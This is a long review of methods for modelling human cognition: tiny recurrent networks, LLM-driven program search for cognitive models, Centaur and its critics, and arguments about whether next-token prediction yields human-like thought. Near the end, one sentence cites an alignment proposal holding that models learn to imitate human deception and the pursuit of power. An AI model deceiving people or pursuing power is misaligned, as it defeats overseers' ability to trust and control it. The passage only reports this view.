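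### Finding where a cognitive model falls short

Randomness in people's choices limits how accurately any model can predict them, and a flexible network trained on enough data gives an estimate of this limit, called the noise ceiling. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes how Agrawal and colleagues turned this into a method called "scientific regret minimisation" in 2020. They compared the network's prediction for each choice with a cognitive model's and looked for the largest gaps.

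Comparing the cognitive model with a network's predictions can reveal errors that a comparison with the choices themselves would miss. Suppose that people would take a certain gamble 70 per cent of the time, but only 15 people have faced it. The share who take it will typically differ from 70 per cent by about 12 percentage points, so a cognitive model that predicts 58 per cent would look acceptable. A network learns from thousands of similar gambles, so its prediction for this one may be much closer to 70 per cent, which makes the cognitive model's error easier to detect.

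In 2021, Peterson and colleagues applied a network to about 13,000 problems of choice under risk. According to Oh and Gobet, it captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Without being given Prospect Theory, it also reproduced the theory's S-shaped curve, in which each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. It showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on its context in ways that no theory had included. In 2023, Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of four-in-a-row, a board game. Comparing the networks with a cognitive model that searches ahead through possible moves exposed systematic failures in the model that nobody could have found from the raw data alone.

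Eckstein and colleagues identified which part of Q-learning was at fault. They replaced one part of the model at a time with a small network that could learn any formula, as Peterson and colleagues had done with theories of gambling.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Best Q-learning model | 60.6 |
| The same, but with any formula for updating the chosen option | 60.8 |
| The same, but the update can also depend on the other options' values | 65.4 |
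| The update depends on a separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3 |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3 |

Letting the network learn its own update formula made no significant difference, and the formula it learned was close to the linear rule of ordinary Q-learning. An equation search in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, 2025) favoured a nonlinear rule, so the shape of the formula may depend on the data or on what else the model includes. The result rules out a large class of theories, since no other update of the same kind would have closed the gap, but adding the separate memory closed it completely.

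In the model with the separate memory, the new value of an option depends on the latest reward and on the memory of earlier rewards, but not on the option's previous value. This contradicts the central idea of Q-learning, that people keep a running average. Suppose an option pays 80 points and then 60 in one case, and 40 and then 60 in another. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, Q-learning gives the option a value of 62.5 in the first case and 52.5 in the second, so it predicts that people are more likely to repeat the choice in the first. People were more likely to repeat it in the second, as if they expected a rising payoff to keep rising. They also tended to try all four options in turn or to stay with one for a long time, and only the model with the separate memory came close to matching both patterns.

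The most important variable in this memory controlled how strongly rewards affected values. It also correlated with people's response times, which were not in the training data. This correlation is better evidence about people than another percentage point of accuracy would have been. But people often speed up as a task goes on, and the network's memory also changes steadily, so the connection may be indirect.

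### Networks with one to four units

A network with dozens of hidden units is hard to interpret, but simple tasks may not require that many. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small networks to individual animals and people in six tasks. For two monkeys, who made 15,500 choices in the version with swapping payoffs, a network with two units predicted their choices best. For mice in a more complicated task, the network needed four units. In every animal dataset, the best network predicted choices better than any of the more than 30 cognitive models, and larger networks did no better than tiny ones.

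These networks are small in that they carry few quantities from trial to trial. A network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the cognitive models have between 2 and 10. The networks' advantage therefore comes mainly from more flexible rules for updating these quantities.

With only one unit, a single number describes everything the network has retained. Ji-An and colleagues use the logit of the current preference:

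L = log( P(A) / P(B) )

L is zero when the animal is indifferent and positive when it prefers A. The monkeys' task has four possible events, because the animal chooses A or B and then either wins or does not. If we plot the change in L against its starting value for each event, the four curves describe the complete rule.

Different theories predict different curves for how a monkey's preference changes after each outcome. When a monkey wins on an option it had come to avoid, Q-learning predicts a large change in preference because the prediction error is large. A Bayesian model, in which the monkey infers which option is currently better, predicts a small change because one contrary result barely changes a firm belief. Repeated failures make a Q-learner indifferent between the options, whereas a Bayesian learner treats a failure on one option as a win on the other. One monkey's curves looked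 like Q-learning on both points. They also bent in ways that none of the cognitive models allowed, which means that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

After an unrewarded choice, Q-learning lowers the value of the chosen option towards zero, whereas the two-unit network moved it towards the value of the other option. If Q(A) is 0.2, Q(B) is 0.5 and the rate is 0.3, an unrewarded choice of A lowers Q(A) to 0.14 under Q-learning but raises it to 0.29 under the network's rule. Under this rule, an unrewarded choice weakens a preference but never reverses it. When Ji-An and colleagues added the rule to a Q-learning model, the model outperformed versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the network. Because the rule is an equation, researchers can now test it without the network.

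Human data are harder to use because the people in these experiments made only 150 to 200 choices each. A tiny network trained on one subject alone needed 500 to 3,000 choices to beat the cognitive models. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, with each person's identity as an input, and then distilled it into a small network for each person. For one mouse, this method reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, but for interpretation Ji-An and colleagues used networks with three or four variables and approximated their rules with linear equations. The human rules they describe therefore come from networks that missed some of what was predictable in people's choices.

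They suggest other designs for more complex behaviour, including disentangled networks. Such a network can have more units, but training adds noise to each one and penalises the network for every bit of information that gets through. Units that don't improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty stop passing on information, and ideally each remaining unit tracks a single quantity. On rats' choices in a two-armed bandit task, a disentangled network did about as well as an unrestricted network and the best hand-built model.

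### Programs that write cognitive models

A person still has to turn a network's curves into equations, but a large language model can propose the equations directly, as computer code. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch, a tool that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the better ones. For each of three species in a reward-learning task, the search found a program that outperformed the best existing cognitive model.

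Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, used a quicker procedure that takes hours. They gave a language model a description of the task, the choices of a few participants and a template, and asked for three different cognitive models. Ordinary software fitted these to other participants, and the language model received the best one as feedback for the next of ten rounds. The score was the Bayesian information criterion:

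BIC = k·log(n) − 2·log(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to all of a person's choices together. Lower scores are better. The table compares the best generated model with the best hand-built one.

| Task | Hand-built | Generated | What was new in the generated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product from four expert ratings | 52.0 | 39.4 | One number shifts the rule between following the best expert and counting all of them |
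| Two-armed bandit, with both payoffs visible | 85.2 | 78.0 | A separate record of what the rejected option would have paid |
| Two-stage planning | 437.4 | 432.5 | Different learning rates after common and rare events |
| Learning three or six responses | 275.2 | 267.3 | The number of responses to learn changes the speed of gradual learning |

The difference in the planning task was not statistically significant. The largest improvement, in the product task, may be due more to having fewer parameters than to better prediction. The generated model used one parameter, compared with four in the hand-built model. If each person made 100 choices, each parameter would add 4.6 to the score, so using three fewer would lower it by 13.8, more than the whole difference of 12.6.

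Rmus and colleagues also concluded that their models captured most of what is predictable in people's choices, because the models did about as well as Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments. But in the bandit task, the generated model's loss was 26 and Centaur's was 54. Centaur was therefore far from the noise ceiling in this task, and matching or beating it does not show that little remains to be explained.

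Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough search so far, reported in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They first searched for the programs that best fitted the recorded choices. Across five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, these programs gave the choices an average probability about 4 percentage points higher than hand-built models did, and they matched recurrent networks overall, but they were long, repetitive and almost unreadable. The researchers then searched for simpler programs that kept a stated share of this improvement. The simplest programs, which had to keep only half of it, were simpler than the hand-built models by a standard measure of code complexity.

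For people choosing among four options, the simplified programs revealed the same fault in Q-learning that Eckstein's networks had revealed. In the programs, a new reward replaces the value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. This would explain why people preferred rising payoffs. If an option gives 80 points and then 60, its value is now 60, but the earlier 80 has raised the values of the alternatives. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but they are not independent, because three researchers worked on both.

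Code is easier to read than weights, but readers can still misinterpret it. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs, the rule for the chosen option looked like Q-learning's gradual update. They discovered the overwriting only when they automatically removed parts of the code and checked whether the fit got worse. In programs for rats, they could often delete an entire learning system with a familiar name with little or no loss of fit. A variable called "learning rate" may contribute very little to learning, and a language model trained on the psychological literature is likely to use familiar names even when they don't describe what the code does.

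### Recovering the rules of simulated learners

Researchers also test these methods on simulated learners whose rules they wrote. Ji-An and colleagues' tiny networks predicted the choices of simulated Q-learners and Bayesian learners as well as the true rules did, and the best network had as many units as the rule had variables. Disentangled networks have recovered how hidden quantities changed over time and the form of the rules that updated them. Eckstein and colleagues generated choices from each of their models and could generally tell which model had produced them, because the restricted models could not reproduce the behaviour of the more flexible ones.

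*Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* describes a network trained on simulated Q-learners to estimate parameters, such as the learning rate, on every trial. It recovered the parameters of new simulated learners. When the researchers applied it to people, the estimates fluctuated more in those with psychiatric diagnoses than in healthy people. But success with simulated Q-learners does not show that people are Q-learners, and the network would produce a learning rate even for someone who chose by an entirely different rule.

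Rmus and colleagues' language model correctly found two simple rules for using expert ratings. It also found the two learning rates of a simulated learner that responded differently to good and bad surprises. However, the template they supplied for human bandit data already contained two learning rates, so if they used it here too, the prompt contained the answer. Another simulated learner had "stickiness", a tendency to repeat its last choice whatever the reward. For this learner, the language model wrote a rule in which the values of unchosen options decay. Rmus and colleagues describe the two rules as similar and report this as a recovery, but I would count it as a failure.

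Stickiness and decay can have identical effects after a single choice. Suppose A and B are both worth 0.5, every payoff is 0.5, and the learner chooses A. A stickiness of 0.1 favours A by 0.1. If instead the value of B decays by 20 per cent, it falls to 0.4, which also favours A by 0.1. The effects differ if the learner chooses A five times in a row and then B once. Stickiness now favours B by 0.1. With decay, the value of B has fallen to 0.16 after the five choices, and a learning rate of 0.3 brings it back only to 0.26. The value of A has meanwhile decayed to 0.4, so decay still favours A. The two learners are therefore likely to make different choices next. They also differ in what they remember, because the learner with stickiness keeps only its last choice, while the learner with decay has partly forgotten what B was worth.

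This mistake matters more than its size suggests, because researchers often propose both stickiness and forgetting to explain how people choose. The bandit model that Rmus and colleagues discovered in human data includes forgetting but not stickiness, and they present this as an insight because it makes stickiness unnecessary. However, their own test shows that the method can find forgetting when the true mechanism is stickiness.

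### Rival rules and differences between people

People's choices, like those of simulated learners, can have more than one plausible explanation. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which describes another program search, gives an example from reversal learning. The usual model explains differences between people by separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The discovered program instead has a single learning rate, and the values of unchosen options decay. The usual model may therefore describe someone as learning more from success than from failure when the discovered program would describe the same person as forgetting quickly. On a planning task, the search worked better when it started from an established model, so its results depend partly on its starting point.

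More data can settle some of these disputes. For rats choosing between two options, the hand-built models stored a single preference, while the programs found by Kasenberg and colleagues stored a value for each option. Two values can decay at different rates, so the two kinds of model can predict different choices. But a program that stored the sum and difference of the two values could make exactly the same choices as one that stored the values themselves, and Anderson's argument applies fully to that pair.

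Kasenberg and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees a match between their programs and the brain, and they call the programs candidate hypotheses. They test a hypothesis by deriving a surprising prediction from it. Most models imply that the longer someone has stayed with an option, the more likely she is to return to it after trying another. But in two of the programs, a single different choice erased the habit, and beyond a certain length, longer runs made a return less likely. People's choices showed this pattern. It is not quite a fresh prediction, since the researchers looked for it in the dataset that had produced the programs. They say the real test would be new experiments of a very different kind or brain recordings.

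Most of these methods also look for one rule that fits everybody. Castro's and Kasenberg's programs use the same steps for everyone and vary only the numbers. The best program may therefore not describe any one person correctly, as with networks trained on many drivers at once. Eckstein and colleagues point out that the reward sensitivity in their model changed within each participant, so it did not merely reflect differences between people. Ji-An and colleagues give each person a separate network, but that network learns from one trained on everybody. It might never learn a strategy that only one participant in a thousand used, over 150 choices.

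The remaining worry is the tasks, since Ma and Peters warn that simple tasks have many solutions. Ji-An and colleagues agree that we should expect about one or two variables when an animal has only two options. They defend such tasks for the control they give the experimenter, and take their human results as a sign that the method can handle more. Four-in-a-row shows that a richer task is possible with more than a million players. It is less clear how far any of the rules applies beyond the task it came from. Kasenberg and colleagues obtained quite different programs from their five datasets, although psychologists have often used much the same model for all five. The datasets differed in species as well as task, so we don't yet know whether someone who overwrites the value of a key on a keyboard does the same when choosing between two roads to work.

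## Language models fine-tuned on psychology experiments

Psychologists fitted each earlier network or program to choices from a single laboratory task, so these models could not show whether a person decides the same way in different tasks. A single model for many tasks needs them all in a common format, and written language can describe most experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments as text and trained a language model, Centaur, on them.

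### How Binz and colleagues built Centaur

The collection of transcripts, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, or about 178 each. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, trial by trial, starting with the instructions. Double angle brackets mark each key the participant pressed. In an example from Binz and colleagues, the participant chooses between slot machines B and C, presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing. In other transcripts, people choose between lotteries, remember letters, predict the weather from tarot cards, or take spaceships to planets in search of treasure.

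The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on Psych-101. The loss was the one used in behavioural cloning, and it counted only the tokens inside the brackets. Centaur therefore earned nothing for predicting instructions or payoffs, and in effect became a clone of about 54,000 people at once. (The other tenth of the participants were held out.)

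Fine-tuning left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained a small addition to each layer, called a low-rank adapter. If X is a layer's input and W its original weights, the output becomes

Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

where α sets the strength of the adapter. L₁ condenses the input into eight numbers, and L₂ turns those eight numbers into a change in the output. Eight is the adapter's rank. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together have 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15 per cent to the number of parameters, or about 105 million. Training took five days on one graphics processor and went through the data only once, because longer training led to overfitting.

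Nearly everything in Centaur therefore comes from Llama, whose training data probably already included text about many of these experiments. We have to compare Centaur with Llama to find out what the records of people's choices added.

### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur first on the held-out participants, then on experiments missing from Psych-101. One was the spaceship task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another was a bandit task with three options, whereas the bandit tasks in Psych-101 have either two options or more than three. A third used logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, since Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning. The table gives the average loss per response.

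| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three options) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive model in all but one of the familiar experiments.

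The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, however, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and used it for every new person. Centaur could adapt to a new person's habits because its prompt included her earlier choices, while a Q-learning model had to use the same learning rate for everybody. In the altered tasks, the cognitive model's parameters came from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. In the task with three options, its loss was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing, so beating it is not a strong result. The comparison with Llama is fairer, because both language models received the same prompts.

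### Simulated participants

In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice from the participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also let it continue from its own choices in three tasks. In a two-armed bandit task, it earned 54.1 points on average, and people earned 52.8. A statistical test found the two averages equivalent to within 3 points. The test was lenient, because that margin is slightly larger than the standard deviation of people's scores. Very different strategies can also earn the same average. Better evidence of human-like behaviour is that Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people did, unlike many language models.

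The spaceship task separates two ways of learning. Each ship usually flies to one planet but occasionally to the other. If a ship makes one of its rare trips and the traveller finds treasure, someone who simply repeats successful choices will take the same ship again. Someone who plans will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. Some people repeat, some plan, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range, so the model had not just learned how an average person behaves.

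In the third task, participants predicted the moves of players in economic games. Centaur predicted human players correctly 64 per cent of the time and an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time. The original participants also found the artificial player harder to predict.

Namazova and colleagues objected in 2025 that Centaur simulates people poorly when it has to generate the behaviour itself. Good results in three tasks do not show that it simulates people well in the others. The objection matters because Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting anyone, when there are no human choices to put in the prompt.

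### Response times and brain scans

Centaur does not produce response times, but the probabilities it assigns to responses help to predict them. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when the response is more uncertain. Binz and colleagues measured this uncertainty for nearly four million responses using entropy, −Σ p·log(p), which is 0.69 for two equally likely options and 0.20 when one of them has a probability of 95 per cent. Their statistical model accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in response times when it used Centaur's probabilities, 75 per cent when it used Llama's and 77 per cent when it used the cognitive models'. These percentages include variance that the statistical model assigned to groupings in the data, such as slow and fast participants, so the gap between the models is more informative than the 87 per cent.

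They also compared Centaur's hidden units with brain scans of 94 people, who did either the magic-carpet task or an abstract version of it. For each person and brain region, they fitted a weighted sum of the hidden units' values to the activity in two blocks of scanning, then tested it on a third. Centaur's hidden units predicted the activity consistently better than Llama's, and variables from a cognitive model did much worse than either. But the comparison with the cognitive model is poor evidence about which kind of model works more like a brain, because a language model has far more variables to fit. In scans of five people reading sentences, the benefit of fine-tuning was barely significant when all layers were combined (p = 0.045) and not significant in any single layer.

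### From preprint to publication

The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), presented the model as the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Psychologists had wanted this for decades, and Allen Newell had called for unified theories of cognition in 1990. The published article more cautiously describes a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory, and leaves the theory itself to future research. The press release from Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, was bolder than the article, even in its title, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

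The Centaur article proposes that researchers look inside the model for hypotheses about human thinking and test those hypotheses in new experiments. It does not claim that Centaur reaches its choices by the same steps as people.

### Prediction without a theory

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that even the published version of the Centaur paper claims too much. They say that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and that Centaur proposes none, so it leads away from a unified theory and towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

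Orr and colleagues add that a theory must exclude some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall an event more easily as time passes. They think Centaur could reproduce data showing these patterns as readily as real data, and cite Bowers and colleagues' tests of similar examples.

This argument is stronger against the training method than against the finished model. Once trained, Centaur gives specific probabilities for any experiment described to it, and people's behaviour can prove them wrong. But nobody could trace the error to a false assumption about the mind, because Centaur contains no stated assumptions.

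Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. Fine-tuning adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, though, which left less room for memorising the data than the total suggests. Memorising particular sessions would also not have helped Centaur predict the choices of new people.

Orr and colleagues' point about the inputs matters more for the study of thinking. They note that nobody had given the written versions of the experiments to human participants. Psych-101 therefore often pairs people's actions with a description they never read, so it is not quite input-output data. For example, it includes about 150,000 trials by 463 people of a go/no-go task, in which a person has to press a key for some stimuli and hold back for others. For a person, much of the difficulty is in stopping a movement that has already begun. Centaur reads a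 sentence about the stimulus and has no movement to stop, so it must predict people's errors in some other way.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. Their framework for avoiding it, LAPITHS, rates a system on its performance, its generality, and how closely its structure follows that of human cognition.

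They also repeated some of the work on the spaceship task, giving other language models information about the task's structure instead of fine-tuning them. Software looked up relevant documents and added them to the prompt. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without task-specific fine-tuning also closely matched the brain scans. A good fit on this task therefore does not require training on human choices, so it is weak evidence that Centaur learned anything about thinking from those choices. However, the result covers only one task, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real.

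### Hiding the task from the model

Another criticism is that models like Centaur may largely ignore the task. People often repeat themselves or alternate between keys, so a model might predict the next key from the previous ones without using anything else in the transcript. Oh and Gobet describe two studies from 2025 that raised this concern. Xie and Zhu reduced the prompt to the history of choices. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, and in another condition replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the instructions were missing or only the history remained, but each study covered only four experiments.

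Oh and Gobet tested the idea on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained in the same way as Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained when they changed the prompt. With k options, this is

R = (log k − loss with the altered prompt) / (log k − loss with the complete prompt)

With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the complete prompt gives a loss of 0.49 and the altered prompt gives 0.53, R is 0.8. A negative R means the model did worse than guessing.

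| What the prompt contained | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The usual sentences, with vague words for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

With the vague wording, a prompt might mention "some points" instead of the number of points, or "a shape" instead of a small white triangle. This change lowered R from 0.84 to −0.12, eliminating everything the models had gained over guessing. Oh and Gobet report that it "destroys 75.7% of learned information", but that percentage is the change's share of the total fall in R from 1.00 to −0.26. Removing the instructions accounts for 12.5% of the fall, and removing the sentences around the choices for 11.7%.

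The strongest form of the criticism, that earlier choices are enough, is therefore wrong for these models. Xie and Zhu's result held in the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across all 27 tasks. Centaur was not among the eight models, so the evidence about it is indirect.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model that had only lost information should do no worse than guessing. These models did worse, probably because they had learned from complete transcripts and the vague wording was unfamiliar. Some of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with the missing details. Training a new model on the vague transcripts would show how well a model can predict people's choices without those details.

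The small effect of removing the instructions is less worrying than it seems, because a transcript that reports the correct category after every key press makes the sorting task fairly obvious. Misleading instructions would be a harder test, since a person would usually follow them even if the rest of the task looked familiar. The study by Oh and Gobet did not include that condition.

They shuffled the order of earlier trials in two tasks. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects, such as a tablet, a fox and a vent. These trials are independent of each other, and shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other task, people chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling these trials changed the predictions, as it should, because the experiment could never have produced the shuffled sequence.

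A model that passes these tests uses the information people had, in roughly the way the task requires, but it may still process that information quite differently from people. For example, Q-learning updates an option's value gradually, while Kasenberg and colleagues' rule overwrites it, yet hiding the rewards would ruin the predictions of both.

### Smaller models and Psych-201

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to test whether Centaur needed 70 billion. They weighted every task equally when averaging losses, so their results are not comparable with the loss of 0.44 that Binz and colleagues reported. A reproduction of Centaur had an average loss of 0.524 by their method.

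Fine-tuning a model with 0.6 billion parameters reduced its loss from 0.731 to 0.528. The loss of a fine-tuned model from the same family with 14 billion parameters was only 0.019 lower. Matching Centaur took 3 billion parameters with adapters of rank 8, which Centaur used, but only 0.6 billion at rank 32 or above. At rank 64, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters beat Centaur's score. Oh and Gobet stored the small models' weights more precisely than Centaur's, which gave the small models an advantage. More participants of the same kind would not have helped much either. Each doubling of the training data reduced the largest model's loss by less, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last.

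They then tested the models on 18 experiments that the models had not trained on. These came from Psych-201, a newer collection by Binz and others that is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. The first and last rows of the table compare models that read transcripts of the same maximum length.

| | New people in Psych-101 | New experiments in Psych-201 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of eight fine-tuned models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
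| Loss of the 14-billion model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Gain from ten times as many parameters (Qwen family, after fine-tuning) | 0.014 | 0.104 |

On new experiments, most of the small models fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of ten million human choices, predicted people worse than a larger language model that had never trained on it. The models differed in size as well as fine-tuning, and each small model may still have improved on its own base model. But if the small models had learned from Psych-101 how people learn and decide in general, we would expect them to do better on new experiments. They seem to have learned mainly how people behave in the kinds of experiment it contains. A larger base model helps most on other experiments, presumably because it has more knowledge from ordinary text. Binz and colleagues likewise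 found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur did well close to its training data but was less reliable on new experiments.

### Predicting how people read computer code

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on tasks much further from its training. They collected nine studies in which people read computer code and did tasks such as working out its output or rating its readability. Centaur had an average loss of 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama. Centaur did significantly better in seven of the nine studies, but the overall difference was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and nearly half of the responses came from a single study of readability.

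The researchers also removed parts of the prompt. Centaur's advantage shrank to 0.13 standard deviations without the code, and to about the same level without the task description. It grew to 0.43 without the participant's earlier answers. Llama therefore relied more on earlier answers than Centaur did. We would expect the opposite if fine-tuning had taught Centaur to copy patterns in people's responses. Lehmen and colleagues conclude that Centaur had learned regularities of human cognition that also apply to reading code.

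Part of Centaur's advantage over Llama may come from having learned the format of the answers. The advantage increased sharply when the prompt contained no useful information, and Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur had learned to expect single-character answers. It may also have learned that people make mistakes, which would reduce its loss even if it had learned nothing about why they make them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and 20 per cent of people get it wrong. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93, while one that gives it 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. Models that assign less extreme probabilities have fewer very large losses, and Centaur's losses did vary less than Llama's in all nine studies. Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur only with Llama, so they could not separate knowledge of how people read code from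 a general expectation that people are unreliable.

### Centaur as a noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet do not regard their models as theories of cognition, because the models do not specify a mechanism. They recommend using the models to estimate the noise ceiling, which psychologists can use to find where a cognitive model falls short. The masking results matter for this use because, if a network reached its accuracy by exploiting a habit of pressing the same key, the gap between the network and a theory of learning would reveal nothing about learning.

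Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way. In the experiment they chose, people picked one of two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. The researchers gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers. It generated the hypothesis that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. As a cognitive model, this rule had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The AIC is a measure similar to the BIC, and lower scores are better.

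Binz and colleagues then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it, or at least that is what the pattern suggests. They therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average:

score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

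Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two worst like product B. A scores 1 for any value of σ. B scores 1.19 if σ is 0.5 and 0.70 if σ is 0.8, so people who put enough weight on the best expert choose A. The old rule always predicts B. The new model scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read its steps. The hypothesis about those steps came from DeepSeek-R1 and Binz and colleagues, who used Centaur to find which choices still needed explaining.

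A ceiling estimated this way may be too low, as it was in Rmus and colleagues' bandit task, where a psychologist who trusted Centaur would have stopped looking for improvements too soon. Oh and Gobet's models agree closely, but they all learned from the same data by the same method, so their agreement does not rule this out. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 64 reduced the smallest Qwen model's loss from 0.528 to 0.513, so at least that model had not reached its limit. Oh and Gobet consider their estimates unvalidated for kinds of experiment missing from Psych-101.

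More data of the present kind would also not show how the same person behaves across experiments, because neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 links a participant's data from one experiment to another. A model trained on them can learn that some people plan in the spaceship task and that some people trust the best expert, but it cannot learn whether these are the same people.

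## Language models trained on human writing

Most of Centaur's abilities come from Llama, which Meta had trained on ordinary text. Writing is by far the largest record of what people have produced with their minds, but it leaves out most of what they perceived. A restaurant review contains the words the writer chose, but not the taste of the soup, the noise from the next table, or the sentences she deleted. A driving log pairs every action with a camera image, whereas a language model has to predict each word from the earlier words alone.

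The training is otherwise behavioural cloning, with the next token as the action. Developers call the result a base model. They then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give correct answers.

### The argument that prediction leads to human thought

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has summarised the optimists' argument that text is the "shadow" of the processes that caused it, so a model that learns to predict text learns to predict those processes. Yudkowsky (2023) quotes him in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* but draws a very different conclusion. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a proposal for making AI systems safe, goes further than Sutskever and describes the training as "distilling" human intelligence into models, which learn to imitate nearly every kind of human behaviour, including deception and the pursuit of power.

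Training a language model on human writing is only loosely comparable to distillation. Stanton's student models received the teacher's probability for every label, and many still copied their teachers poorly, whereas a text contains only the word that the writer used at each point.

Sutskever's starting point is sound, because people's thoughts are among the causes of what they write. The next step is that a good predictor has to take these causes into account. If c stands for everything relevant that the text omits, the best possible prediction of the next word w is

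P(w | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(w | text, c)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities for c. Suppose that 20 per cent of reviewers who write "The soup was" had cold soup, that half of them continue with "cold", and that nobody else does. The best model gives "cold" a probability of 0.1. To do so, it needs to reflect how often restaurants serve cold soup and how diners complain about it. The reviewer needed neither of these facts, because she remembered the soup. A model can therefore take account of the causes of a text without going through the writer's steps.

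The argument is stronger when everything the writer used is already on the page. For example, the number that follows "36 + 59 =" depends only on the two numbers before it, and a model that has not memorised the sum has to calculate it. But there are many ways to add two numbers, so even here the argument supports a match in behaviour, not in process.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than writing does. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply 101 by 103, but to predict what follows 10,403, a model has to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Predicting someone's made-up nonsense word would also take remarkable insight into that person, though anyone can make one up. He adds that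 an actress who can predict which mistakes a man will make is not necessarily prone to them herself.

Models also work under different constraints from people. A person might spend an hour on a verse that a model has to predict word by word, with a fixed number of layers for each token. Othello-GPT worked under similar constraints, and it seems to have relied on many local rules that no person would use. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on this different and harder task came to think as people do.

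Commenters on his essay accepted that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. Some objected to his claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human", since people also pursue goals that nobody achieves perfectly. For anyone interested in human thought, a more important gap is that the argument describes what perfect prediction would require. Real models are far from perfect, and they might have got as far as they have mostly by using regularities that people use too. His comparison with flint has a similar weakness. He points out that someone who predicts how a handaxe will chip does not behave like flint, but flint does no calculating, so it has no procedure for the predictor to share.

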